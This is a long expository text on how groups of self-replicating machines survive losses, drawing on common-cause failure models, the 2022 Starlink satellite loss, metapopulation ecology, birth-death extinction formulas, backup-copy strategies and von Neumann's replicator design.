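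According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, assuming that a shared event disables every unit is reasonably accurate in some cases for up to three or four redundant units, but generally too pessimistic for larger groups. The binomial failure rate model instead gives each unit its own chance of surviving a shock. The original version tended to underestimate the risk of losing many units at once, so analysts added lethal shocks, which no unit survives.

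Shocks can be the main risk to a group even when most units survive them. Rausand and Lundteigen analyze a system of three identical devices that works as long as one of them does. Shocks occur twice as often as any one device fails by itself, and each device has a 20% chance of failing in a shock. A shock therefore disables all three only 0.8% of the time. But shocks account for about 94% of the average probability that the system will not work when needed, because three separate failures so rarely coincide.

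### The Starlink loss of February 2022

On 3 February 2022, SpaceX launched 49 satellites for its Starlink network during a period of geomagnetic storms, disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field caused by activity on the Sun. The company lost 38 of them, according to the National Weather Service's *NOAA, satellite industry leaders identify solutions after a geomagnetic storm* (2022).

A safety precaution left the satellites especially exposed. SpaceX released them into an orbit that came within about 210 km of the Earth, far below their planned altitude of about 540 km, so that air drag would quickly bring down any satellite that failed its first checks. According to the company's statement, printed in SpaceRef's *Geomagnetic Storm and Recently Deployed Starlink Satellites* (2022), the storm warmed the upper atmosphere and made it denser at that height, which raised drag by up to 50% compared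 with earlier launches. Controllers turned the satellites edge-on to the air, but the drag kept most of them from leaving this position to start climbing, and they fell and burned up.

The National Weather Service calls the storm conditions minor, but the satellites had little margin for extra drag. Its forecasters had been issuing notices since 30 January, although they had no alerts for satellite drag. Knipp (2022), in *Space Weather Impact on Starlink Satellite Launches (and Implications)*, puts the air density at about 50% above normal globally and more than 125% above normal in places. *Tracking Reentries of Starlink Satellites During the Rising Phase of Solar Cycle* (2025) adds that the satellites had to keep their solar panels facing the Sun, which increased drag.

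Independent failures could not plausibly explain a loss on this scale. *NORAD tracking of the 2022 February Starlink satellites and the immediate loss* (Guarnieri, Tsurutani and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual success rate of Starlink launches at about 97.5%. If each satellite had an independent 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of losing 38 or more out of 49 would be less than one in 10^50.

How the storm destroyed so many satellites is less certain. Guarnieri and colleagues found that NORAD, the North American aerospace defence command, never listed 32 of the satellites in its tracking data. They assume these were lost immediately after launch, and argue that none of three published explanations accounts for such a quick loss. However, they acknowledge that NORAD may have had trouble finding satellites that were falling fast or were far from their expected positions.

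Eleven satellites survived and climbed to their working orbits. Under the beta-factor model, all 49 would have been lost, so the event is better described as a shock that each satellite had some chance of surviving. The satellites had separated after release, but this did not help because they were all still in the same dense air. Two places count as separate sites for a given hazard only if it cannot reach both.

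Launching in batches gave SpaceX some protection. Knipp's timeline shows earlier launches on 6 and 19 January, so the storm caught only one batch at its most vulnerable stage. *SpaceX-Sailing Close to the Space Weather?* (Hapgood, Liu and Lugaz, 2022) reports that SpaceX raised the initial orbit to 300 km for the next launch, on 21 February, which meant carrying 46 satellites instead of 49. Avoiding the hazard therefore reduced the payload by about 6%.

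### Resettling empty sites

A group that can replicate has another advantage from dispersal, because units from a surviving site can resettle one that has died out. Ecologists have studied this process in animals that live in scattered patches of habitat. Richard Levins introduced the standard model in 1969 to describe insect pests in farm fields:

dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep

Here p is the fraction of suitable patches that are occupied, c is the rate at which each occupied patch sends out colonies, and e is the rate at which occupied patches die out. Colonies set out at a total rate of cp. A fraction 1 − p of them reach empty patches, and the rest land on occupied ones and do not raise p. Local extinctions empty patches at the rate ep.

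The occupied fraction stops changing when cp(1 − p) = ep. Dividing both sides by p gives c(1 − p) = e, so the equilibrium is

p = 1 − e/c

This is above zero only if c is greater than e. An occupied patch lasts 1/e years on average and sends out c colonies a year, so the population persists if the average patch sends out more than one colony before it dies.

For machines, a patch is a place that can support a working group, such as an ore deposit with enough sunlight or a data centre with spare computers. A patch is colonised when enough units arrive to start a group that can later send out its own colonies. A local extinction is the loss of the last working unit in a patch, although the patch stops contributing to the wider population as soon as its group can no longer make new units.

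If c = 0.3 and e = 0.1 per year, the equilibrium is 1 − 0.1/0.3, or two-thirds, so 20 of 30 suitable sites would be occupied. Each year, two of the 20 die out, and the 20 send out six colonies. A third of those reach empty sites, so the group gains two sites and the number stays at 20.

If e doubles to 0.2, the occupied fraction halves to one-third. If e reaches 0.3, the group eventually disappears from all 30 sites, even though each could still support it.

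Levins's model treats every site as identical and equally easy to reach. *Metapopulation Persistence in Random Fragmented Landscapes* generalises a later model by Hanski and Ovaskainen in which distance affects how easily colonists reach a site, and populations at better sites die out less often and send out more colonists. According to *The dynamics of disease in a metapopulation*, when suitable sites are scattered at random, colonists that travel only to neighbouring sites tend to find them already occupied. If suitable sites are clustered, short journeys can be an advantage. Levins's model also assumes a large number of sites. With only five, chance extinctions could empty them all even if c is well above e.

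Newcomers from occupied sites can also strengthen a dwindling population, making local extinction less likely. *When Local Extinction and Colonization of River Fishes Can Be Predicted* describes this process, which ecologists call the rescue effect. Levins's basic model leaves out this effect because it keeps the extinction rate e constant. If the rescue effect halved e from 0.1 to 0.05, the occupied fraction would rise from 67% to 83%.

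Rescuing a damaged group can take fewer machines than resettling an empty site. If the lunar group in the earlier example lost both of its assemblers, one assembler from another site would let it build robots again. If the site were empty, resettling it would take a digger, a smelter and an assembler.

### Hazards that strike distant sites together

Resettlement and rescue both depend on some sites still working when others fail. Levins's equation represents local extinction only by its average rate, so it does not distinguish between sites dying out one by one and sites dying out all together.

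A group can survive a shared hazard if it leaves enough occupied sites and enough time for them to refill the others. If the average loss stays at 10% of occupied sites per year but comes from an event that destroys every site once in ten years on average, c is still three times e. However, the first event ends the group, which has only a 5% chance of lasting 30 years. If an event instead destroys half the occupied sites every five years, and no sites die out in between, the occupied fraction would settle into a cycle with c = 0.3, falling from about 71% to 36% at each event and then recovering.

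Ecologists have found similar effects of shared conditions. Changes in separate populations partly cancel out when they happen at different times, according to *Disturbance and nutrients synchronise kelp forests across scales through interacting Moran effects*. Synchronised changes make the total vary more and can increase the risk of extinction. *Metapopulation dynamics in a changing climate*, a study of a butterfly that lives in scattered habitats, attributes growing synchrony among its populations to increasingly similar weather across the region. It warns that migrants are less likely to make up for local extinctions that happen at the same time.

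Movement between sites can also make populations rise and fall together. *Dispersal and metapopulation stability* (Wang, Haegeman and Loreau, 2015) modelled populations in a randomly varying environment and found that migration steadied each local population but also synchronised them. When all the sites were alike, the two effects cancelled out, and the total population varied as much as it would have without migration. This result concerns variation in population size, so it does not rule out the benefit of resettling empty sites.

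For machines, sites have to be far enough apart that a single hazard cannot reach them all. Two solar-powered groups on opposite sides of Mars would both have lost sunlight in the dust storm that ended contact with the Opportunity rover. In the example of five units at five sites, adding a 0.001 yearly chance of an event that destroys every site would raise the chance of total loss from 0.000015 to about 0.001. Different equipment can help when distance does not. Nuclear-powered units, for example, would not need sunlight during a dust storm.

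The astronomer Avi Loeb recommends placing self-replicating machines at many sites across the universe in *Self-Replicating Machines*, an opinion piece in The Debrief. He accepts that copies give no protection if the environment can support none of them. His example is the brightening Sun, which will end life on the Earth's surface in about a billion years.

### The costs of spreading out

Dispersal has drawbacks even when it works. *Optimizing Metapopulation Sustainability through a Checkerboard Strategy* notes that dividing a population is always harmful if it would be stable as a single large one. Dispersal is worthwhile only if a whole site might fail.

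Some units are lost on the way, so c in Levins's model should include only the colonies that arrive and start working. If each occupied site sends out 0.3 colonies per year but half are lost in transit, c is 0.15. With e = 0.1, this loss lowers the occupied fraction from two-thirds to one-third. If two-thirds of the colonies are lost, c is no greater than e and the group cannot persist.

Travel also uses energy. *Exploration and Coverage with Swarms of Settling Agents* (Rappel, Ben-Asher and Bruckstein, 2022) presents rules for small drones that spread through an unknown building. Flying drains their batteries quickly, so some drones land and act as beacons for the others. In one family of rules, beacons in a fully covered area display a "closed" signal, which spreads back towards the entrance and keeps later drones from flying to areas that are already full. The signal reduced the number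 of drones and the energy needed, but the drones required better sensing and signalling.

Delay also reduces c, because a new colony may die before it can send out others. If a colony takes five years to build up its equipment, then at e = 0.1 it has a 39% chance of dying out during that time, which cuts the effective value of c from 0.3 to about 0.18. Long distances also delay help, and broken communication links can leave each site to operate alone.

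The least obvious cost is that local groups may become too small to work. Suppose 12 units have the same yearly risks as before, 10% for each unit and 1% for each site, but the task needs at least three units at the same site. Units cannot move between sites during the year. The k-out-of-N formula, with the site risk added, gives the following chances that no site can do the task at the end of a year:

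| Arrangement | Chance that no site can do the task |
|---|---|
| One site of 12 units | 1.0% |
| Two sites of 6 | 0.013% |
| Three sites of 4 | 0.024% |
| Four sites of 3 | 0.60% |
| Six sites of 2 | 100% |

Two sites are the safest choice here. With four sites, the loss of any one unit stops work at its site, which removes most of the benefit of dispersal. With six, no site has enough units to do the task, even before any fail. A higher risk of losing a whole site would favour more sites, and a task that needs more units would favour fewer.

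### A dispersal rule for robots that often crash

A group can still spread despite losing units in transit if it can keep sending more. *Fast Uniform Dispersion of a Crash-prone Swarm* (Amir and Bruckstein, 2019) proved this for robots that fill an unknown area from a single entrance. The area is a network of connected locations, and the swarm has finished when every location has a permanently settled robot.

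A settled robot points to the location it came from, which must contain another settled robot. Each location has room for one settled robot and one moving robot. When a moving robot gets its turn to act, it follows one rule:

1. If a neighbouring location contains exactly one robot, and that robot points to the moving robot's current location, move there.
2. Otherwise, if a neighbouring location is empty, move there, settle, and point back to the previous location.
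3. Otherwise, stay put.

The pointers form a branching trail that leads moving robots to the edge of the settled area. A robot only has to sense how many robots are next to it and whether a settled robot is pointing at its location, so it needs no map, memory or contact with a central controller.

A robot may crash and disappear whenever it tries to move. Amir and Bruckstein limited the number of crashes by time t to ft/4, where f is at least 0 and less than 1. (They call it c, but it has nothing to do with Levins's c.) Each robot acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. They proved that, with a probability approaching 1 as the area grows, the swarm finishes within about

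8n / (1 − f)

The area fills most slowly when it is a single-file corridor, where robots delay one another and only about t/4 of them enter by time t. At most ft/4 of these crash, so at least (1 − f)t/4 remain. The area is full when it holds 2n robots, one settled and one moving at each location. Setting (1 − f)t/4 equal to 2n gives the time limit, t = 8n/(1 − f). For a given f, the limit grows in proportion to the size of the area, and f = 0.5 doubles it compared with no crashes. The limit holds even if the crashes come at the worst possible moments.

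Amir and Bruckstein also ran simulations, 30 for each combination of area and crash level, with crashes that were not chosen to cause the most trouble:

| Area | Locations | Average time with no crashes | Average time with f = 0.75 | Robots crashed with f = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 121 | 463 | 715 | 39% |
| Indoor layout | 300 | 1,791 | 3,894 | 56% |
| Single-file corridor | 300 | 1,677 | 3,727 | 66% |

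The swarm finished well within the theoretical limit of 9,600 for 300 locations at f = 0.75. In the corridor, it took just over twice as long as it did without crashes, although two-thirds of the robots were lost. Crashes slowed the swarm less on the open grid, because robots could go around one another.

The result depends on optimistic assumptions. Settled robots never fail, so the trail of pointers is permanent, whereas real robots also wear out or freeze while standing still. Crashed robots never block the way, unlike the switched-off robot in the tunnel experiment by Aina and colleagues. The swarm also has an unlimited reserve of robots at the entrance. In the corridor with f = 0.75, it had to send in about three robots for each one that survived, and a self-replicating group would have to build all of them.

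## Replication rates, loss rates and the chance of extinction

A group of self-replicating machines has to build units faster than it loses them. Even then, a small group can die out if it loses all its units by chance before it has grown.

### The birth-death process

The simplest model of a group of self-replicating machines is the linear birth-death process. Each unit makes new units at rate b (the replication rate) and fails permanently at rate d (the loss rate). Both rates are constant over time and the same for every unit, regardless of its age or how many other units exist. William Feller studied this process in 1939, and Kendall's *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process* (1948) extended the solution to rates that change over time.

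After t years, a group that started with n units has an average size of

n × e^((b − d)t)

so average growth requires b to be greater than d. Suppose b is 0.12 per year and d is 0.10. A unit then works for ten years on average and makes 1.2 copies in that time, which is b divided by d. The average group grows by about 2% a year.

The average size is misleading for small groups. A group that starts with one unit has an average size of 2.7 after 50 years, but there is a 76% chance that it has no units left by then. The average is above one only because the groups that survive have about 11 units each.

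The chance of eventual extinction takes only a few steps to derive. Call it q for a group that starts with one unit. Either the unit fails before it makes a copy, which has probability d/(b + d), or it makes a copy first, which has probability b/(b + d). In the second case there are two units, and both of their lineages have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore

q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d)

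This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. If b is no greater than d, extinction is certain. That includes the case where the two rates are equal, even though the average size of the group then never changes. If b is greater than d, the correct solution is d/b. With n starting units, all n lineages have to die out, so

chance of extinction = (d/b)^n

Geritz (2011), in *Stochastic Population Models*, reaches the same formula by comparing each starting size with the next. For b = 0.12 and d = 0.10, the chance of extinction is about 0.83 for one unit, 0.16 for ten and 0.01 for twenty-five. With d still at 0.10, small changes in b make a large difference:

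| Replication rate b | Extinction from 1 unit | From 10 units | From 25 units | Starting units needed for a risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 49 |
| 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 26 |
| 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.00004 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.00000003 | 7 |

Much of the risk of extinction comes early. With b = 0.12, a group of ten has a 16% chance of ever dying out, including a 6% chance of doing so within 50 years and a 12% chance within 100. A group that survives this period has usually grown large enough to be fairly safe.

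Raising d/b to the power n is correct only if the lineages die out independently. *Multiscale Modelling of Birth-Death Processes* (2026) makes the same assumption when it combines the extinction probabilities of separate lineages. The assumption fails if units compete for the same materials, if they need one another to replicate, or if a common-cause failure can destroy many of them together. In the lunar group of diggers, smelters and assemblers, none of the six robots could found a lineage alone, so treating them as six lineages would make the group look much safer than it is.

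### Delay and wear

In the basic model, a new unit starts replicating immediately. A real unit may first have to be charged, tested or fitted with tools, and it can fail before it has made any copies.

If the delay is τ years, a new unit has a probability of e^(−dτ) of lasting long enough to replicate. The average number of copies per unit that survive to make copies of their own is therefore

(b/d) × e^(−dτ)

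and the group can persist only if this is above one. With b = 0.12 and d = 0.10, the longest tolerable delay is about 1.8 years. Beyond that, extinction is certain from any starting number. Even a one-year delay raises the chance of extinction for ten mature units from 0.16 to 0.44.

Biologists have found the same kind of threshold in more detailed models. *Extinction conditions for a two-sex branching process with random mating* (2026) proves that a population dies out if females average fewer than one daughter over their lifetimes, counting those that die young. *Adding a fecundity-survival trade-off to a discrete population model with maturation delay* (2025) describes earlier work which found that, all else being equal, a species goes extinct if its members take longer than a critical time to mature.

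A longer build could produce a sturdier machine, which could offset the effect of the delay. If a three-year delay came with a loss rate of 0.08 instead of 0.10, each unit would produce an average of 1.18 copies that survive to replicate, almost the same as the 1.2 for a unit with no delay and a loss rate of 0.10.

Wear can also reduce the number of copies a unit makes, by slowing its replication as it ages. *Branching random walks with ageing* (2026) models individuals that reproduce more slowly as they get older, and proves that in many cases survival depends only on the expected number of offspring. In the example with no delay, if a unit's replication rate fell by 2% a year, its expected number of copies would drop from 1.2 to exactly 1, so the group would eventually die out.

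### Why a group with a maximum size dies out

In the linear model, a group that avoids early extinction grows without limit and becomes safer as it grows, but real groups run out of ore, sunlight, space or computers.

*Some stochastic models for structured populations* (Bansaye and Méléard, 2015) adds competition by making each unit's loss rate rise with the number of other units. Extinction is then certain, however weak the competition and however far the replication rate b exceeds the baseline loss rate d.

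The reason is easiest to see when a group can have at most K units. In any year, there is some chance that every unit fails before any replicates. This chance may be tiny, but it is never zero, and it is smallest when the group has K units. If s is this smallest chance, the group's chance of lasting t years is at most (1 − s)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. In practice, a group is more likely to dwindle over many years than to lose every unit in one, so it usually dies out sooner than this limit suggests.

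Spreading the units over several sites doesn't rule out extinction. *Finite size scaling of survival statistics in metapopulation models* (2024) adds chance to a model like Levins's, with limited room at each site, and finds that the whole network always dies out eventually.

Eventual extinction can take a very long time, so *On the Establishment, Persistence, and Inevitable Extinction of Populations* (2014) treats the risk of early extinction separately from how long an established population lasts. For a group with a high enough maximum size, (d/b)^n still gives a good estimate of the risk of early extinction. The average survival time of an established group still has to be estimated.

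Geritz calculates how long a population with room for 20 individuals survives. A lone individual reproduces at nearly twice the rate at which it dies, but reproduction slows as the places fill up, and the population tends to stay near ten. On average, the population lasts 66 times as long as one individual.

Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, give a formula for the same model that becomes accurate when the number of places, M, is large. With R = b/d for a group with plenty of room, the average survival time is

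T ≈ R / (d(R − 1)²) × √(2π/M) × exp((ln R − 1 + 1/R) × M)

The last factor dominates, so survival time grows roughly exponentially with the number of places. For R = 2, the formula gives 53 unit lifetimes with 20 places, somewhat below Geritz's figure, about 1,800 with 40 places, and about 2.9 million with 80. A group with R = 1.2 needs far more places. To last around 8,000 lifetimes, it would need about 500, of which some 80 would usually be occupied.

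Ovaskainen and Meerson add that extinction times are exponentially distributed in almost any model, provided the group starts large enough to avoid early extinction. An established group's chance of lasting t years is therefore about exp(−t/T), where T is the mean time to extinction. This is the same form as a single unit's reliability.

### Independent losses and bad years

Survival times in the millions of lifetimes are suspect. These models assume that each unit's luck is independent, so good and bad luck nearly cancel out in a large group. But a bad year affects every unit at once, so its effects don't average out, even in a larger group.

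Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, compared the two kinds of chance by considering each separately. In his model, a population grows at an average rate r until it reaches a ceiling K, and it counts as extinct when it falls to one individual.

With independent births and deaths, the average survival time grows almost exponentially with K, roughly in proportion to

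e^(aK) / K, where a = 2r/V₁

V₁ measures how much chance makes individuals differ in how long they last and how often they reproduce. In the birth-death process, it equals b + d.

When conditions vary from year to year, the growth rate of the whole population varies with them. If V is the variance of that growth rate, the average survival time grows in proportion to

K^z, where z = 2r/V − 1

This is a power of K, so for large K it is far smaller than an exponential. The formula applies only if z is positive. If z is negative, survival time grows only with the logarithm of K.

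With b = 0.12 and d = 0.10, Lande's formulas give very different results for these cases, even though average growth is 2% a year in every column. The standard deviation of the yearly growth rate is 14 percentage points for the moderate swings and 28 for the severe ones.

| Maximum size | Independent losses only | Moderate swings only | Severe swings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 units | 1,100 years | 2,100 years | 80 years |
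| 50 units | 47,000 years | 4,500 years | 110 years |
| 100 units | 190 million years | 9,400 years | 140 years |

Independent losses are a greater danger than moderate swings to a group of 25 units, but they hardly matter to a group of 100. A real group faces both, so the shorter time is the better guide.

In the last column, doubling the maximum size adds only about 30 years, because the group shrinks in the long run even though its average growth rate is positive. For example, a group that alternates between growing by 50% one year and shrinking by 40% the next has an average growth rate of 5% a year, but it loses a tenth of its units every two years because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Lande's long-run growth rate, r − V/2, is +1% a year for the moderate swings and −2% for the severe ones. *Expand or better manage protected areas* (2025) uses a similar formula and makes the same point about wildlife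 populations, which variability alone can drive to extinction because good times don't fully make up for bad ones.

Lande treated catastrophes separately, as sudden events that each destroy a fixed share of the population. Survival time again grows as a power of K if the population recovers between events on average, but only with the logarithm of K if it doesn't. A group growing at 2% a year takes about 35 years to recover from losing half its units. If such losses come more often than every 35 years on average, a higher maximum size does little to extend the group's survival.

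Whether catastrophes or environmental swings are the worse threat to a large population depends on how large and how frequent the events are. Earlier ecologists had concluded that catastrophes were always the worst threat, followed by environmental swings, but Lande showed that this ranking came from models in which the population was already shrinking in the long run. He also argued that earlier work had been too pessimistic, since a modest-sized population with solid long-run growth can survive either for a long time.

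Ovaskainen and Meerson point out that the approximation behind results like Lande's is reliable only when growth is slow, which suits the 2% example but not machines that multiply quickly. Lande also assumed that one year's conditions don't affect the next year's. According to an analysis that Ovaskainen and Meerson review, survival time hardly depends on maximum size when poor conditions last much longer than the group needs to recover. Recovery takes about 1/r, or 50 years in the example. For a group that can double in a few months, several years of poor conditions would count as long.

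### Growing with the logarithm of time

A group with a fixed maximum size cannot last forever, but one that keeps growing might. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculated how slowly a group can grow and still have a chance of lasting forever.

Suppose each copy has a probability p of failing in any period, independently of the others, and the group makes good all its losses before the next period begins. If it has N(t) copies in period t, the chance that they all fail in that period is p^N(t). The chance of surviving every period is the product

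(1 − p^N(1)) × (1 − p^N(2)) × (1 − p^N(3)) × …

If there is at least one copy in every period, this infinite product is above zero exactly when the sum of all the terms p^N(t) is finite. If N stays constant, the risk is the same in every period, so the sum is infinite and extinction is certain. The sum is finite only if the risk shrinks fast enough over time.

Sandberg and Armstrong showed that logarithmic growth can be enough. If N(t) = log_a(t), then

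p^N(t) = p^(log_a t) = t^(log_a p)

The sum of a power of t is finite only if the exponent is below −1, so here a must be less than 1/p. Rounding N(t) to a whole number doesn't change the result, as long as the group always has at least one copy.

If p = 0.1 per year, a must be below 10. A group could keep two copies for the first ten years and then add one each time its age grows by a factor of about 3.2. It would have four copies by year 100, six by year 1,000 and only 12 after a million years, and its chance of surviving forever would be about 88%. If it kept two copies and never added any, its chance of lasting even a century would be 37%.

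Adding a copy only each time the age grows tenfold would be too slow. Each period would be ten times as long as the one before, with a tenth of the yearly risk, so every period would carry about the same total risk, and there would be infinitely many periods.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) had already shown that a group can have a chance of lasting forever without exponential growth. Its example is data stored on hard drives, each with a 50% chance of failing in a year. The owner starts with one drive, adds one every year and rebuilds any that fail. The data have a 28.9% chance of lasting forever. Most of the risk falls in the first two years, and the total risk over all time equals that of keeping the data on a single drive for 1.79 years. Sandberg and Armstrong's result is stronger because logarithmic growth needs far fewer copies than Eubanks's scheme, which would require a thousand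 drives after a thousand years.

The number of new copies needed is also modest. Sandberg and Armstrong's printed formula for the copying rate mistakenly uses the share of copies that fail instead of the share that survive. With the corrected formula, the number of copies each survivor has to make per period falls towards p/(1 − p), or about 0.11 when p = 0.1. Nearly all of these copies replace lost ones rather than enlarge the group.

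The demanding assumption is that the group replaces every loss in time. Units that replicate at random do much worse. Kendall's solution for changing rates, which *The fixation probability and time for a doubly beneficial mutant* (2016) restates, implies a different condition for their survival. Let m(t) be the average number of descendants that one unit has after t years. With a constant loss rate, the group has a chance of surviving forever only if the sum of 1/m(t) over time is finite.

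Neither logarithmic nor linear growth passes this test. The average size of an uncoordinated group has to grow faster, for example with the square of time. The difference arises because a group that counts its copies returns to its planned number after every loss, while a group that replicates at random may stay small for a long time after a run of bad luck and then have another.

For software, replacing a copy can take seconds if spare computers are available, so Sandberg and Armstrong's assumption is plausible. A replacement robot that takes months to build may not be ready before the next loss. The group also needs a reliable way to notice losses. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest using several independent systems to manage the copies, and further systems to replace any that break down. The number of these systems would also have to grow with the logarithm of time.

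Fewer copies would be needed if the risk to each one fell over time. If each copy's yearly risk fell in proportion to 1/t, a single copy would still be certain to fail eventually, but two would have a chance of lasting forever.

### Growing when losses are correlated

Everything in the logarithmic result depends on p^N(t), which assumes independent failures. Partial correlation is less of a problem than it might seem. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a group of M copies in which a fraction f always share the same fate. Those copies count as one, so the chance of losing everything in a period is

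p^(1 + (1 − f)M)

If half the copies always survive or fail together, 22 copies are as safe as 12 independent ones. The group then needs about twice as many copies, but the number still grows only logarithmically with time. Even if correlated losses meant squaring the number of copies, the group would need 144 instead of 12 after a million years.

A constant risk to the whole group is different because, as in the beta-factor model, extra copies don't reduce it. If there is a probability ε each year that one event destroys every copy, the chance of lasting t years is at most (1 − ε)^t. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet hitting the planet. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the average survival time changes as follows:

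| Copies | Average survival time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91 years |
| 3 | 500 years |
| 4 | 909 years |
| 5 | 990 years |
| Any number | at most 1,000 years |

Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice. They note that copying can add to these risks, since a large collection of backups might attract terrorists.

A group can therefore last forever only if it keeps reducing the shared risk ε as well as adding copies. Dispersal can reduce ε for some hazards, but ε has to fall quickly. If it were 0.001/t in year t, the yearly risks would still add up to infinity, and extinction would be certain in the end.

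Surviving forever is a harsh standard for an engineer. With a shared risk of 0.001/t and no other risks, a group would have a 98.6% chance of lasting a million years. Analysing survival over unlimited time shows which risks matter most in the long run, but a group that fails this standard may still last longer than anyone needs it to.

Copies can be made independent by varying their behavior as well as by spreading them out. Eubanks contrasts "multiple independent copies" with a "single intelligent system", which makes no copies and survives by predicting danger. He illustrates both strategies with a game in which a player gains a year of life by acting on a safe turn and dies by acting on a deadly one. Suppose odd turns have always been safe, but turn 999 is deadly. If every copy acts on every odd turn, they all die on turn 999, however many there are, but if some copies skip certain turns,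 any that skip turn 999 survive and can rebuild the group.

A single system has to foresee turn 999. If it can rewrite its own program, it also has to foresee whether it will one day remove the rule that keeps it from destroying itself. Eubanks connects this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Eubanks concludes that making many varied copies is more robust than relying on a single system, though either strategy could last a long time.

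The game supports the narrower conclusion that variation helps only if some copies happen to differ in a way that lets them survive. The few survivors are then a small group again. If three units with b = 0.12 and d = 0.10 were left after turn 999, they would have a 58% chance of dying out before they could rebuild.

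## How machines make replacements from materials and parts

The replication rate b is an input to the survival formulas. For physical machines, it depends on how much of the work of making a copy the group does itself and how much people have already done by supplying finished parts.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann worked out what a machine must contain if it is to build a copy that can also replicate. Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, lists the components as a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description of all three. The constructor can build any machine from a suitable description. Replication then takes three steps:

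1. The controller gives the description to the constructor, which follows it as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller gives the same description to the copier, which duplicates it symbol by symbol.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and starts it.

Using the description twice avoids an infinite regress. If the constructor had to build the new description as well, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. The copier avoids this by duplicating symbols without interpreting them. If the controller skipped copying, the new machine would work but could never replicate. Any copying error can pass to later generations.

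Living cells work similarly. Lano compares the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier to an enzyme that copies those instructions. According to an article in Scientific American, von Neumann distinguished the two processes several years before molecular biologists did.

Lano designed a mechanical version made of small cubes. Some cubes are plain, some expand to push others, some glue their neighbours together, some help sort the others by shape, and some dissolve after serving as scaffolding. The description is a tape of cubes with a pattern of bumps and gaps. Sorters separate the incoming cubes by type, and recyclers load each type onto carriers with a matching pattern. A decoder presses the carriers against the tape. When a carrier fits, it releases its cube and the tape moves on. A builder glues the released cubes into sheets and the sheets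 into a machine. Two other machines duplicate the tape, one making short sticks of cubes and the other assembling them. For eight types of cube, the system needs seven sorters, eight recyclers and one each of the other four machines, 19 in all.

The machines contain about 2,280 cubes in total, at about 120 each. The tape that holds the instructions would take 18,240 cubes if it used one eight-cube symbol for each cube in the machines, although Lano gives a figure of 72,960. On either figure, most of the material in each copy goes into the tape.

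Lano tested the machines only in simulation, in a world with no gravity or rotation and an essentially unlimited supply of cubes. Even there, the sorters would recognise only about 4% of randomly oriented cubes on each pass. Lano considers jamming one of the biggest problems, because the machines depend on one another. If each of the 19 machines independently worked 99% of the time, all of them would be working at once only 83% of the time.

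### From ore to a working machine

Lano's system starts with finished cubes, some of which can already move or apply glue. A replicator that starts with raw material has to find it, refine it, make parts, assemble them, test the result and supply power throughout. Stockpiles between steps can cover short interruptions, but the slowest step still limits the replication rate.

Engineers have worked on several of these steps separately. *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports a laboratory process that turns simulated lunar soil into aluminium wire for 3D printing. The process first uses magnets to concentrate anorthite, a mineral that contains aluminium. Slides by Ellery describe Kapvik, a 32 kg prototype rover with a scoop for digging.

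More intricate parts are harder to make. *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, a Space.com article, describes a small motor that Ellery's group made partly from 3D-printed parts. Its printed coils still produced only a weak magnetic field. Ellery expected to have a fully printed motor within months, but thought electronics would take much longer.

Computer processors are especially hard for a replicator to make because the equipment needed is large, heavy and expensive, and the replicator would have to copy that too. *Concepts for 3D Printing-Based Self-Replicating Robot Command and Coordination Techniques* (2017) concludes that the supply of processors may be the main limit on how many robots a group can build.

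Testing matters because a faulty new robot may do more harm than no robot, as the anchored swarms showed. The available power sets a minimum time for making each copy. If a copy takes 100 megawatt-hours to make and the group can spare 20 kilowatts, the work takes at least 5,000 hours, or about seven months. A solar-powered group on the Moon that stopped work every night would need about 14 months.

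### Closure and the part that runs out

A replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply itself. In Ellery's slides, closure of information is a separate requirement, which a system meets if it can store and process all the instructions for making itself. Using one component for several jobs shortens those instructions. For example, an electric motor can also store energy as a flywheel.

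A high percentage can be misleading. Suppose a 500 kg robot can make everything in a copy of itself except 50 grams of processors. Its closure by mass is 99.99%, but the processors still limit replication. If the group has a stock of S processors and each robot needs m of them, then

number of new robots ≤ S / m

With 60 processors and two per robot, the group can build 30 robots, however much ore it finds. A group of six robots with a loss rate of 0.10 per year loses 0.6 robots a year on average, so the processors would last about 50 years.

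Building the robots sooner would not get around the limit. The original six and the 30 new ones each last ten years on average, so they provide 360 robot-years of work whether the group runs six robots at a time or all 36 at once.

If the group salvages a fraction s of the processors from its lost robots, the total number of robots it can ever have rises from 36 to about 36/(1 − s), or 72 if it salvages half.

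Regular deliveries remove the fixed total but limit the group's size. If v processors arrive each year and the loss rate is d, the group can sustain

N = v / (m × d)

robots on average. Two processors a year would sustain ten robots. Whoever controls the deliveries therefore has some control over the group.

The degree of self-replication, which is different from closure, is the ratio of the whole system's complexity to that of its parts. Chirikjian suggests several ways to measure complexity, such as the number of solid pieces, the energy needed to make them, or the length of the program that controls production. Adding up the complexity of the parts can understate that of the whole, because gears assembled into a transmission can do things that loose gears cannot.

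The 2017 paper on 3D-printing robots gives another formula, from earlier work by Lee, Moses and Chirikjian:

D = (C_min / C_max) × (C_total / C_ave) × (1 / C_ave)

C_min, C_max and C_ave are the lowest, highest and average complexity of the modules, and C_total is the sum of their complexities. For a robot made of four identical modules, the simple ratio is four, however complex each module is. The longer formula gives 4/C_ave, so the score falls as the modules become more complex. This seems a fairer way to score machines built from elaborate ready-made parts, but it makes the score depend on the units used to measure complexity.

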